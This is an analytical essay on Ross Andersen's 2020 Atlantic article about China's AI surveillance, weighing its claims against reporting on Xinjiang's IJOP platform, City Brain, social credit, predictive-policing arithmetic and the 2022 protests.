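# Ross Andersen's "The Panopticon Is Already Here": AI and surveillance in China

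## What the article says and how it argues

*The Panopticon Is Already Here* (2020), by Ross Andersen, is a magazine article about the Chinese government's use of artificial intelligence to watch its people. Andersen was then a deputy editor of the American magazine *The Atlantic*, which published the piece online in late July 2020 and in its September print issue. Magzter's *The Atlantic Magazine* (2020) lists the print version as "When China Sees All". The September cover carries the titles of only two pieces, by Ed Yong and Ibram X. Kendi, according to Jon Allsop's *The Atlantic's Ed Yong tells the whole story of America's pandemic* (2020) in the Columbia Journalism Review, though readers often call Andersen's article a cover story.

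Andersen starts from the claim that Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state, wants algorithms that identify likely dissenters in real time. He reports that a crude version already runs in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, and that Chinese companies sell similar tools abroad. If these technologies are successfully combined, he thinks, the party could control more than a billion people to a degree no earlier government has achieved, and autocrats elsewhere could buy the same system ready-made.

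Andersen went to Beijing in the summer of 2019, carrying a burner phone and a wiped laptop, and interviewed Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He also spoke to Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer under Donald Trump. Most of the rest comes from other people's work: the anthropologist Darren Byler's account of how Uyghurs hid their phones, the findings of an activist who broke into a face-recognition system in 2018, and the promotional claims of companies that sell the equipment. Everything Andersen describes seeing for himself is in Beijing, so his account of Xinjiang is a synthesis that is only as reliable as the reporting it draws on.

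### The prison in the title

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described the panopticon in letters he wrote in 1787, later printed as *Panopticon; or, the Inspection-House*. Cells line the inside of a circular building, and an inspector sits in a tower at the centre. He can see into every cell, while blinds and partitions keep the prisoners from seeing him. He can't watch hundreds of people at once, but the prisoners never know when he is looking, so they have reason to behave as if he always is. Bentham thought the plan would also suit workhouses, hospitals and schools. The British government finally rejected his prison in 1813.

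The idea of the panopticon outlasted the building, largely because of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In the passage reprinted as *Foucault panopticon* (2024), he emphasizes that inmates know they may be watched at any moment but can never check whether they are, so fear controls them more than the guard does.

Andersen expects the state to welcome false positives, meaning harmless people whom the system flags as threats, because every wrongful flag teaches others to watch their own behaviour. This fits the idea of the panopticon closely. But he also imagines a system that stops a suspect from buying a train ticket, or locks her in a room until the police come, and this works whether or not people have disciplined themselves. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic, whose argument Real Life's *Outside the Tower* takes up, holds that automated surveillance mostly works this second way, by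 applying force from outside without relying on people to police themselves.

The difference matters for judging the article because a system meant to keep certain people out has to actually work, whereas a panopticon only needs people to believe that the surveillance works.

### The argument

Andersen's whole case rests on the premise that AI lets Xi do without the many people surveillance once required. Mao Zedong divided cities into grids, in which local informers kept "sharp eyes" on their neighbours, and Xi has reused the phrase as the name of a camera programme. Human watchers also get tired, and Andersen gives the example of a Stasi officer on the late shift.

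The premise is also legal and political. Nobody in China can refuse to give the state the data it wants. Citizens can't vote Xi out, there is no independent court to hear a complaint, and there is no free press to which a company could leak a secret demand. The law obliges private firms to help the intelligence services. Andersen thinks Americans are also struggling against a surveillance state, part public and part private, but that their institutions have at least some chance of resisting it.

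On that footing he builds an argument in four steps:

1. Xinjiang is a working trial. The state has found its "test population" in the Uyghurs, and has used the region to tune its tools.
2. The system can spread across China. CETC, the state-owned company that built much of it, advertises pilot projects in Zhejiang, Guangdong and Shenzhen as groundwork for a national rollout. Andersen sees no technical obstacle, and he notes that the government has used big events, such as the 2008 Olympics, to bring in controls.
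3. It will predict and prevent dissent. Once officials join up travel records, friendships, reading habits and purchases under one person's identity, algorithms will find resistance before it happens.
4. Exports will build an authoritarian bloc. Autocrats usually fall to coups or mass protests, both of which take organising, and organising on that scale may be impossible where machines watch everyone.

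The step about exports depends heavily on the one about prediction, because cameras that only help the police find a burglar a week later don't keep a dictator in office. Andersen doesn't separate this from a weaker claim, that police who can identify everyone at yesterday's march can do an opposition movement great harm without predicting anything. The weaker claim requires much less of the technology, and it could be true even if the talk of "precog" algorithms is fantasy.

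### What exists, what he expects and what he imagines

Andersen switches between "is", "will soon" and "could" when describing China's AI surveillance, sometimes within a paragraph, so a quick reader may think all of it is already in use.

Most of the surveillance that Andersen reports as already in place is in Xinjiang. The authorities have locked up more than a million Uyghurs in camps. Those outside the camps meet a checkpoint every few blocks, and the police make them install phone apps that search chat logs for Quran verses and images for Arabic script. At so-called health checks, officers take blood, DNA, voice recordings and photographs of the face, and algorithms match the photographs with camera footage. A police database can record that somebody has begun leaving home by the back door. Elsewhere in China, he reports hundreds of millions of cameras, a rule that telecom firms must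 scan the face of every new phone customer, and a pandemic app that gave people a colour code for disease risk while quietly sending their data to the police.

The account of Xinjiang is the best-supported part of the article, but it fits poorly with the premise about manpower. Andersen reports that the government has moved thousands of Han Chinese "big brothers and sisters" into Uyghur homes to eat with families and monitor them, that police officers scroll through phones by hand, and that interrogators call on the relatives of people who stay abroad too long. This is evidence that a state can combine machines with a huge number of people, but much weaker evidence that the machines can replace the people, as a rollout to a billion others would seem to require.

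Andersen also writes that in the "near future" cameras could identify everyone who enters a public space. The government "might soon" hold an automatically compiled profile of every citizen, with millions of data points and a score for the threat that person poses to the party. Algorithms would update the score continuously, and if it rose, the system could restrict the person's movements without human involvement. He predicts that over "the next few years" Chinese firms will refine their exports into complete surveillance systems that a dictator can plug in and use.

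Some of the article is speculation, which Andersen mostly signals. City Brain is Alibaba's software platform for combining and analysing a city's sensor data. Andersen writes that it or a successor "may even be able to read unspoken thoughts" in the coming decades, if the state taps brain-computer interfaces. He suggests it could also take in sound from smart mattresses or send drone swarms after an unidentified face.

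The title blurs these distinctions. "Already here" fairly describes life in Xinjiang as Andersen reports it, but for the rest of China the panopticon is a forecast. The print title, which uses "when", is perhaps more accurate.

### His own cautions

Roughly halfway through the article, Andersen qualifies his forecast. He calls even China's most complex systems "brittle". City Brain has not yet integrated its surveillance functions, and in 2018 a government camera mistook a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. Most personal data in China is still scattered, even within single companies, and the government has no central store of it, partly because its agencies fight over jurisdiction.

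Andersen then sets much of this aside because he sees "no hard political barriers" to joining the data, and he cites the law that makes private firms help the intelligence services. That law gives the state a claim on what Alibaba holds, but it doesn't make one ministry share its files with another. If turf wars are part of the reason the data are still separate, they are already a political barrier, and better software won't remove it. The national rollout probably depends most on how hard that barrier is, which is an empirical question.

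### Yi Zeng and the Beijing AI Principles

The article opens and closes with Andersen's visit to Yi, then 37, at the Academy's Institute of Automation. Yi led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a code of ethics that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua University, Peking University and Yi's own institute were among those that endorsed it. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the science ministry and the Beijing city government back the Beijing Academy, and took the code as a possible sign that Beijing was rethinking how it uses AI. At the launch, Yi told the state news agency Xinhua that the principles showed a willingness to open a dialogue with the rest of the world (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019).

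The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* are milder and broader than Andersen's description of them as a manifesto on AI's potential to interfere with autonomy, dignity and privacy. Seven of the 15 principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance, and their subjects range from employment to long-term research on superintelligence. The signatories ask that people's privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights be "sufficiently respected", but don't define "sufficiently". They also urge open platforms to avoid data monopolies, which is odd in a Chinese code because, on Andersen's account, the monopolist to worry about in China is the state. They don't mention police or surveillance, or name a body to enforce the principles.

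Andersen was therefore right to ask Yi what mechanism would make the principles prevail if they conflicted with the government's interests. Yi had talked freely until then. He had said that he hated the software some Chinese schools use to check whether pupils are paying attention, and that the principles were his life's work, though people dismissed them as an official show. He had little to say about a mechanism. He said that researchers brief the government, even Xi himself, on the risks, and that the government is still learning. When Andersen pressed him, Yi said that he personally was "still in a learning phase on that problem".

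Yi's answer is limited evidence, because a scientist at a state institute was never likely to tell a foreign journalist, on the record, how to thwart the security services. Still, it agrees with the text he drafted, which contains no mechanism for doing so. Yi's standing has grown since. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Judging by their titles, these posts allow him to advise but not to forbid. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, he was still arguing that developers should build empathy and moral judgement into AI models, alongside outside governance by many parties, according to *AI Safety Risks Come to the Fore*, a China News Service report by Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026).

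Before he left, Andersen asked Yi to imagine that he had built an AI that outdid humans at everything except empathy, and had locked it away until he could add that. In this scenario, the security services break down Yi's door and demand the password, because they want to run the AI in a billion robot soldiers. Asked whether he would hand it over, Yi said he would destroy his computer and leave.

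### Who could stop it

Near the end, Andersen returns to that imagined refusal and writes that taking power from such a government may require a million similar acts of civil disobedience. He concludes that only China's citizens can stop what he describes, and that until they do, free people elsewhere can only hope that the most intelligent machines are built outside China.

Andersen leaves a tension in his argument unresolved. If pervasive surveillance makes large-scale organising impossible, it disables the one force he thinks could prevent it. His conclusion makes sense only if there is still time to organise before the data are combined, and he found few signs that anyone was doing so. Chinese citizens did not seem "radicalized against surveillance", and the pandemic may have made them more pliant. In Hong Kong, more than a million people had marched, and a few had pulled down a lamppost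 they suspected contained a face-recognition camera, but Xi responded with a national-security law.

The lack of public criticism on the mainland is hard to interpret, however, because censors remove political criticism of AI. For that reason, an analysis in Lawfare warns against taking the Chinese public's acceptance of the technology at face value. Its example of open dissent is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised face recognition in 2019 and was one of the few prominent people to challenge AI surveillance. Her case is some evidence that people do object, and also that openly objecting is risky, since so few others did.

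### Reception

The article circulated quickly. Longform, a site that recommended magazine journalism, picked it on 31 July 2020, and the conservative American blog Hot Air ran an excerpt under the title *China is the first surveillance superpower* (2020). On 2 August the article reached the technology site Slashdot, where the thread *Will China's AI Surveillance State Go Global?* drew 109 comments. Some readers saw the article as another part of an anti-China campaign in the American press. Others pointed to PRISM, the US surveillance programme, and said that most governments want these tools and would get them from an American start-up if not from China. In a thread called *Eye-opening* on a forum for critics of the technology industry, one reader objected to framing the issue as a race between two powers, since any country could use the same technology against its own people.

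Signed replies to the article are hard to find, but researchers and journalists later tested the same claims without naming it. ChinaFile, an online magazine, reviewed some 76,000 government procurement notices and found the coordination of China's cameras "partial at best". *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, proposes the idea of a "panopticon bluff", which opponents of a regime can call by showing people how much the algorithms get wrong.

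## How the surveillance systems work, in Xinjiang and across China

The police in Xinjiang run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that gathers data on everybody in the region and sends officials the names of people to investigate. It is the closest system in China to the one Andersen describes. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a phone app that officials use to enter data and receive orders. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it for the group's report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and rebuilt some of its screens from the code.

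The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers. They could see what officers had to record and which situations triggered an alert, but not the real data or the central software, which they call "largely a black box". The version they studied dates from November 2017.

### What the IJOP collects

The system collects some of its data automatically. Cameras record people and vehicles, and "wifi sniffers" pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, people walk through what the police call "data doors", which read their phones' serial numbers without their knowledge. In July 2016, petrol stations began making drivers swipe an identity card while a camera reads the number plate. The system also uses data on electricity use and parcel deliveries.

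Officials collect much of the rest by hand. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 cadres from government agencies, state firms and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. The app prompts officials for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, car colour and bank account. They also log whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools. Most of these are foreign messaging services, such as WhatsApp, or virtual private networks, which get around censorship. The authorities take fingerprints and iris scans, along with the DNA and blood samples that Andersen reports, from all residents aged 12 to 65.

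Joining these records is relatively simple because many of them include the person's national identity number. A car, a phone account and an electricity meter each have a registered holder. When a camera records only a face or a number plate, recognition software can link the image to an identity number.

### From a flag to a camp

The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some are religious or political, such as unofficial imams and people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. The many others include people who stopped using their smartphones, people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door, families with more children than the law allows, and anyone who suddenly sells everything and moves.

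The IJOP also sends an alert when records don't match or somebody departs from what it treats as normal. Each alert comes with questions for an officer to answer:

| What sets off the alert | What the officer must find out |
|---|---|
| Somebody other than the owner buys petrol for a car | Whether the owner lent, sold or hired out the car |
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether it has new appliances, building work, a farm, or tools with no domestic purpose |
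| An identity card goes "off-grid" | Whether the holder is, for example, at school, in hospital, in detention or outside Xinjiang |
| Somebody stays abroad "for too long" | Which country they went to, why, and whom they know there |
| A relative opens a new phone account | Why the relative wanted a new number |

The officer questions the person or the family, sometimes searches a phone, and picks an explanation from a menu. The officer then marks whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The process can be faster at checkpoints, where the app may prompt officers to take down the person's details, hold them for interrogation or arrest them on the spot.

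Surveillance in Xinjiang can restrict people's movements as well as lead to detention. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had just been released from police detention when he set off an alarm entering a shopping mall. The police advised him to stay away from public places and explained that they updated the blacklist every day. Blacklists and card readers were already imposing the kind of restrictions that Andersen expects from a future algorithm.

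Others who were flagged were sent to camps. In one case, police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who had travelled to Xinjiang from abroad. He told them that new phones came with WhatsApp in the country where he lived, and his wife sent a receipt for the phone. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a "political education" camp.

According to a leaked police bulletin from June 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in the *China Cables* (2019), the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. They detained about two-thirds of the people flagged, so in that week at least, the human check on the software can't have been much of a filter.

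The bulletin gives totals but few reasons. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, does include reasons. Human Rights Watch analysed the list in December 2020 and concluded that the vast majority of people the IJOP had flagged were in detention for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" after receiving four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and found that it belonged to her sister.

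Andersen dates the camps to 2014, which is too early for mass internment. Cadres did begin home visits that year, but Human Rights Watch dates the mass detentions to late 2016, and researchers more often date them to 2017. CETC announced its contract for software to flag unusual behaviour in March 2016. The data system and the mass detentions therefore began at almost the same time, which fits Andersen's argument better than his own dates do.

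### How much of it was AI

The app shows little sign of the learning algorithms described in Andersen's article. Much of the IJOP appears to run on fixed "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a driver who isn't the car's registered owner. Machine learning is used mainly to identify people, and much cruder rules then determine whether they are suspects. The app uses a function from Face++, a Chinese face-recognition company, to compare a person with the photograph on an identity card, and some cameras recognise faces.

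Human Rights Watch couldn't examine the central system, so it may contain more than this. But in 2017 CETC opened a laboratory with police researchers in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. Its list of research topics suggests that they hoped to predict behaviour from people's movements and contacts, and they would have had little reason to research this if the IJOP already did it well.

Every alert made work for officials, one of whom lamented that colleagues had laboured so hard to keep up that their eyes were red. The app also logs where officers are when they submit information and scores them on how well they complete their tasks. Refusing the work is risky, because the same campaign detains officials it suspects of disloyalty. Early versions of the IJOP wrongly rated some people as high risk, and the police had orders to follow the system without question, according to *The party's AI*, a study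 by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

The state still needed many watchers, but the software reduced the need for their judgement and let the state check whether they obeyed. For a government that worries about lenient or disloyal police, that may be as valuable as saving their wages.

### Whether it can spread

Andersen sees no technical obstacle to a national rollout. A small clue in the IJOP app suggests that the IJOP itself hadn't been extended nationwide by late 2017. When a person goes off-grid, the officer can choose "has left Xinjiang" as the explanation. A platform connected to its counterparts in other provinces would presumably have detected the move.

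Labour is a bigger obstacle to extending the Xinjiang system across China. Xinjiang had 200,000 cadres to visit people's homes and roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, or about one cadre for every 65 people. By a rough estimate, China would need more than 20 million cadres to cover its 1.4 billion people at the same ratio. Better software could reduce that number, but nobody has shown a version of the system that works without the visits.

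Surveillance methods have spread into Xinjiang as well as out of it, and each place builds its own version. Chen Quanguo, the party secretary who oversaw the crackdown, brought the region's street-corner police stations with him from Tibet. Beijing had tried dividing neighbourhoods into grids in 2004. Human Rights Watch describes Xinjiang as one of several clusters of surveillance companies, each serving its local government and borrowing from the others. The police platforms in Tibet and Xinjiang are different systems that follow the same strategy, according to Free Tibet's *Decoding China's digital surveillance in Tibet*.

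The best measure of how much surveillance China has built is ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, which draws on 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, and in 2019 at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Project Sharp Eyes, a camera programme named after a phrase of Mao's, received more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) over five years. It began in 2015 to extend coverage to the countryside and connect it to the cities' cameras, and aimed to cover all public spaces by the end of 2020. The police ministry alone oversees the older programmes, but nine party and state bodies issued the founding document for Sharp Eyes, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*.

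Procurement notices are good evidence of what officials want, but weaker evidence that the systems work once officials have them. The notices also show a good deal of frustration. Batke and Ohlberg found gaps between ministries, between higher and lower offices, and between incompatible technologies, and they found no single database that holds all the country's surveillance data. The South China Morning Post's *In China, is Big Brother everywhere?* reported that even the city of Beijing was still looking for a platform to combine footage from some 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments.

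Andersen is wrong to treat integration as nearly a formality, but fragmented systems may be enough for many purposes. Batke told the South China Morning Post that the authorities don't need a perfectly linked national system to track people down. ChinaFile also found the same kinds of equipment in Xinjiang and elsewhere. Monitoring in Xinjiang is far more invasive mainly because officials there target whole ethnic and religious groups. On this view, most Chinese people avoid the same treatment because of whom officials choose to watch, and the government can change that choice faster than it can rebuild its databases.

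The systems in Xinjiang had gaps too. Darren Byler, in ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), describes Vera Zhou, a student from the Hui Muslim minority and a former camp detainee. She had learned to pass checkpoints outside her permitted area by pretending to have forgotten her identity card and acting like a rich Han student. In 2019 she forgot to pretend, scanned her card at a mall, and set off the alarm. Her trick had worked only because checkpoints still relied heavily on the card and on guards' assumptions about who looks suspicious.

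### City Brain, the open database and social credit

City governments have gone further than the central government in joining up their data. Officials now use the name City Brain for other companies' systems as well as Alibaba's. Ryan and colleagues describe one that launched in 2018 in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It tracks 150 "vital signs", such as emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and illegally dumped waste. Village and neighbourhood platforms feed into township platforms, which feed into the district's.

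Plans from 2023 for Zhangjiang, one of the townships, call for software from Baidu, the search company, to analyse camera and drone video. Most of its tasks are routine city management, such as detecting illegally parked cars, street vendors and badly parked shared bicycles. But the software must also detect gatherings of people and raise an alarm, which can be passed up to the district. The plans don't specify what kind of gathering should trigger an alarm.

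It is harder to judge how much this helps the police. Western media reported in 2021 that Pudong's system had at least 290,000 cameras, while a Shanghai outlet had reported in 2019 that the system shared just over 8,000 video channels with the police. The figures come from different years and may count different things, but they suggest that the police don't receive video from every camera in City Brain. In Hangzhou, where the police have their own City Brain system, the police ministry's newspaper reported in 2020 that the software had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. That is impressive, but it is one case, chosen by the police, and they were already looking for the man.

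Andersen also cites a face-recognition system that an activist broke into and that seemed to be connected to City Brain. But according to TechCrunch, which first reported the find in May 2019, a security researcher named John Wethington had come across a database that anyone could open in a web browser without a password. It held face scans of hundreds of people from around at least two small housing communities in eastern Beijing. The software labeled people by ethnicity and could mark them as Uyghur, so the find is good evidence of what customers wanted from such systems, but not evidence of a city-wide system.

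Andersen's account of social credit needs a larger correction. He describes pilot schemes that aim to give every citizen a public reputation score, using data such as their online contacts and shopping. Specialists such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, formerly of the Berlin research institute MERICS, have explained for years that China has no such national score. Social credit consists mostly of blacklists and compliance records, many of them for businesses. Some towns have tried giving residents points, but the detail about shopping sounds more like Sesame Credit, a commercial scheme from an Alibaba affiliate. The blacklists can still hurt people, even without AI. Those who defy a court order to pay a debt, for example, may be unable to buy a plane ticket.

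### Procurement and language models up to 2026

Surveillance spending has continued since Andersen wrote. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, traces purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that the study draws on some 346,000 procurement records. The police are the main buyers, and their purchases include AI tools that identify people by their bodies. They buy largely through Chinese distributors, above all the three big telecom companies, and Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers despite American sanctions. But C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in plans from 2024 and 2025 for Xinjiang data centres.

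Kondi points out that similar surveillance has reached Mongols in Inner Mongolia, even though the party's list of its main enemies, the "Five Poisons", doesn't name them. This supports Andersen's prediction that the methods would spread, at least to other minority regions.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are a newer development that Andersen didn't foresee. They matter for integration because they can read reports and records that nobody has put into a common format. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to its City Brain, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, said its system could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues judge these uses to be at an early stage, and police bureaus have a strong incentive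 to announce that they have fashionable software.

The effect of such a model is clearer in Shanghai's prosecutions. If the model recommends charging a suspect and the prosecutor intends not to, the prosecutor must explain why and fill in an approval form. The same happens when the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation. Because leniency requires extra paperwork, the software, like the IJOP, puts pressure on officials as well as suspects.

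AI already does much of China's censorship. Ryan and colleagues found that automated systems scan posts and delete banned material within seconds, and that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a system that can check workplace group chats. Private messages can be censored too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts how a WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi's recent remark on immortality. The message showed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

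People still handle what the software misses, such as satire and coded references. ASPI researchers looked at 100 job advertisements for censors from 2025 and found that the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 renminbi a month, roughly $420 to $840. Censors also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, which may reduce the number of censors needed.

Some of those advertisements ask for Uyghur or Tibetan. The technology is weakest in the languages of the people the state is most suspicious of, and companies have little commercial reason to build good models for languages with a few million speakers. This gap has mattered more since July 2026, when a law on "ethnic unity" began requiring platforms to delete and report content that undermines it. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that AI cannot yet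 fully enforce the law. When Lopez, a student at the University of Edinburgh, asked for hate speech in Kazakh or Mongolian, the models he tested still wrote it.

His test is indirect, since a model that will write a forbidden sentence might still recognise one when someone else posts it, but its result fits ASPI's finding about DeepSeek and its commercial rivals a year earlier. The state is also backing its own work. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and monitoring public opinion is one of its stated purposes. Lopez and Ottinger think state-backed work of this kind has made progress, though little of it has reached the commercial models.

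## Whether AI can predict and prevent dissent

Andersen's strongest claim is that algorithms will find political resistance before it happens. He is more careful about the result. He writes that large-scale political organisation "could prove impossible" in a hypothetical scenario he discussed with Yi Zeng, in which one country builds complete surveillance systems and sells them to places where democracy is weak or absent.

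Predicting which of a million strangers will protest next month is much harder than matching a protester's face to a photograph, so software that can match faces can't necessarily predict dissent.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

A predictive system typically gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which the police act. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that autocrats have no good option. A low threshold lets the police catch more real opponents but also leads them to go after more harmless people, who then have a grievance, while a high one means they leave more people alone but miss more threats.

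When threats are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags people who aren't threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a million people, ten of them real threats, and a system that is 99 percent accurate. If that means it correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 other people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Across China's 1.4 billion people, the same system would wrongly flag about 14 million.

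Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't solve this. But their own example changes completely if the system makes fewer mistakes about harmless people:

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Number in a million | Threats flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 10 | about 1 in 100 |
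| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | about 10 | about 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

If *p* is the base rate (the share of the population that is a threat), *s* the share of threats the system catches and *f* the share of harmless people it flags, the chance that a flagged person is a threat is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). About half the flags are correct once *f* falls to roughly the base rate, here one in 100,000. Any imperfect system involves some trade-off between missing threats and flagging harmless people, but a better system can reduce both errors.

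The police could also work in two stages, screening everybody cheaply and then looking more closely at the 10,000 people flagged. If the second check were also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the number of people wrongly flagged to about 100. But it would probably use much of the same data and repeat some of the same mistakes.

So the mathematics doesn't rule out Andersen's prediction. It sets a very demanding standard, and the dispute is over whether anyone can meet it.

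### Why the accuracy may be out of reach

Open dissent is rare in China, so a model built to identify dissidents has few examples to learn from. Its accuracy is also hard to measure once the police act on its predictions. If they detain a woman because the model predicts she will protest, nobody finds out whether she would have, so the model could appear to be always right even if nearly all its predictions were wrong.

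People also change their behaviour. One man, Zhang, has spent years seeking compensation for the torture of his family during the Cultural Revolution. To avoid being stopped, he turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys several train tickets to false destinations, according to a New York Times investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted. But turning off his phones alerts the police, who come to his house to check that he hasn't left for Beijing, according to Techdirt's *The Future Of Policing In China Is Pervasive, Surveillance-Driven Law Enforcement* (2022). The police didn't need an algorithm to discover Zhang, but his case shows how closely they can follow a known petitioner.

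The data may mislead too. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), argues that after decades of censorship, Chinese data reflect what people are prepared to say in public, which is a poor guide to what they will say in a crisis. It cites simulations by the political scientist Eddie Yang suggesting that adding more of the same data would help little. This objection is strong against models that read public posts, weaker against those that use private messages, and weakest against those that use location and payment records, which don't depend on people being candid.

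Officials also introduce errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have reason to hide unrest when Beijing demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. New software won't remove those incentives. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe AI policing as a "workaround" for a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi has brought under central authority but never unified.

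The clearest evidence that Chinese companies are trying to predict dissent comes from a 2025 leak of files from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams, which were exploring whether large language models could combine people's locations, social ties and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals, and anticipate what they would do next and with whom. In 2024 the teams discussed "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run AI, and moved towards knowledge graphs, an older way of storing facts and the links between them. Benson and Goldstein, who want tighter American controls on chip exports, think the shortage slowed Geedge down. They also say the accuracy of such systems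 is unclear and may be lower than the designers hope.

Some of what Chinese police call prediction is early detection, which is much easier. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy published a patent document for a system that combines cameras, acoustic sensors and official reports to spot "potential mass incidents" early. The system raises an alarm as an incident starts to develop and learns from footage of any it misses, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). This could help police break up a crowd in its first minutes, but only after people have decided to protest.

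Most claims of success come from people with something to sell. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* describes a police technology conference where it was hard to tell which systems worked and which were hype aimed at police buyers. In *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji (2026) calls AI a main driver of public safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. Even if AI caused the drop, it may not work as well on organised dissent, which is far rarer than ordinary crime and so provides far fewer cases to learn from.

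### Whether the state minds false alarms

These false alarms may not bother the state, since Andersen expects it to welcome the fear they cause. The arithmetic partly supports him. Under the 99 percent test, a harmless person has a one percent chance of being flagged and a dissident has a 99 percent chance, so people are still much safer staying out of politics. The test can therefore deter people from joining a protest even though almost everyone it flags to the police is harmless.

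Xinjiang is also evidence of how much error a government will tolerate, since a state willing to lock people up for using WhatsApp doesn't need precise software. The authorities there interned about eight percent of the region's Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, while the 10,000 false flags in the worked example are one percent.

Treating the Han majority this way would be much riskier. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people learn from false alarms that obedience won't keep them safe, and grow angrier. Frightened citizens also pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", so rulers lose track of what people think. The pandemic partly tested this argument, because the government imposed digital controls on almost everybody for nearly three years.

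### Health codes and the protests of 2022

A red code in China's pandemic apps could keep people from travelling or even leaving home. Some people received one by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the codes against depositors after several rural banks had frozen their savings. An official investigation found that the officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red to keep them from coming to the city to protest.

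Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a failure of the system, but the officials failed to keep it quiet, not to predict who might protest. They already knew who had lost money, and they used the codes against the people they meant to target. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Depositors still gathered in Zhengzhou in July, where men in plain clothes beat them.

A larger failure followed in November. A fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them. The next day, residents marched in Urumqi, the capital of the most closely watched region in China. The crowds seem to have been mostly Han, whom the police watch less closely than Uyghurs. Protests then spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper instead of signs with forbidden words.

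Surveillance didn't prevent the White Paper protests, but it helped the police trace people afterwards. Paul Mozur, Claire Fu and Amy Chang Chien reported in The New York Times in December 2022 on a young man in Beijing who had covered his face and changed his jacket to lose the officers following him. The police rang the next day to say his phone had been near the protest. Twenty minutes later they were at his door, though he hadn't told them where he lived.

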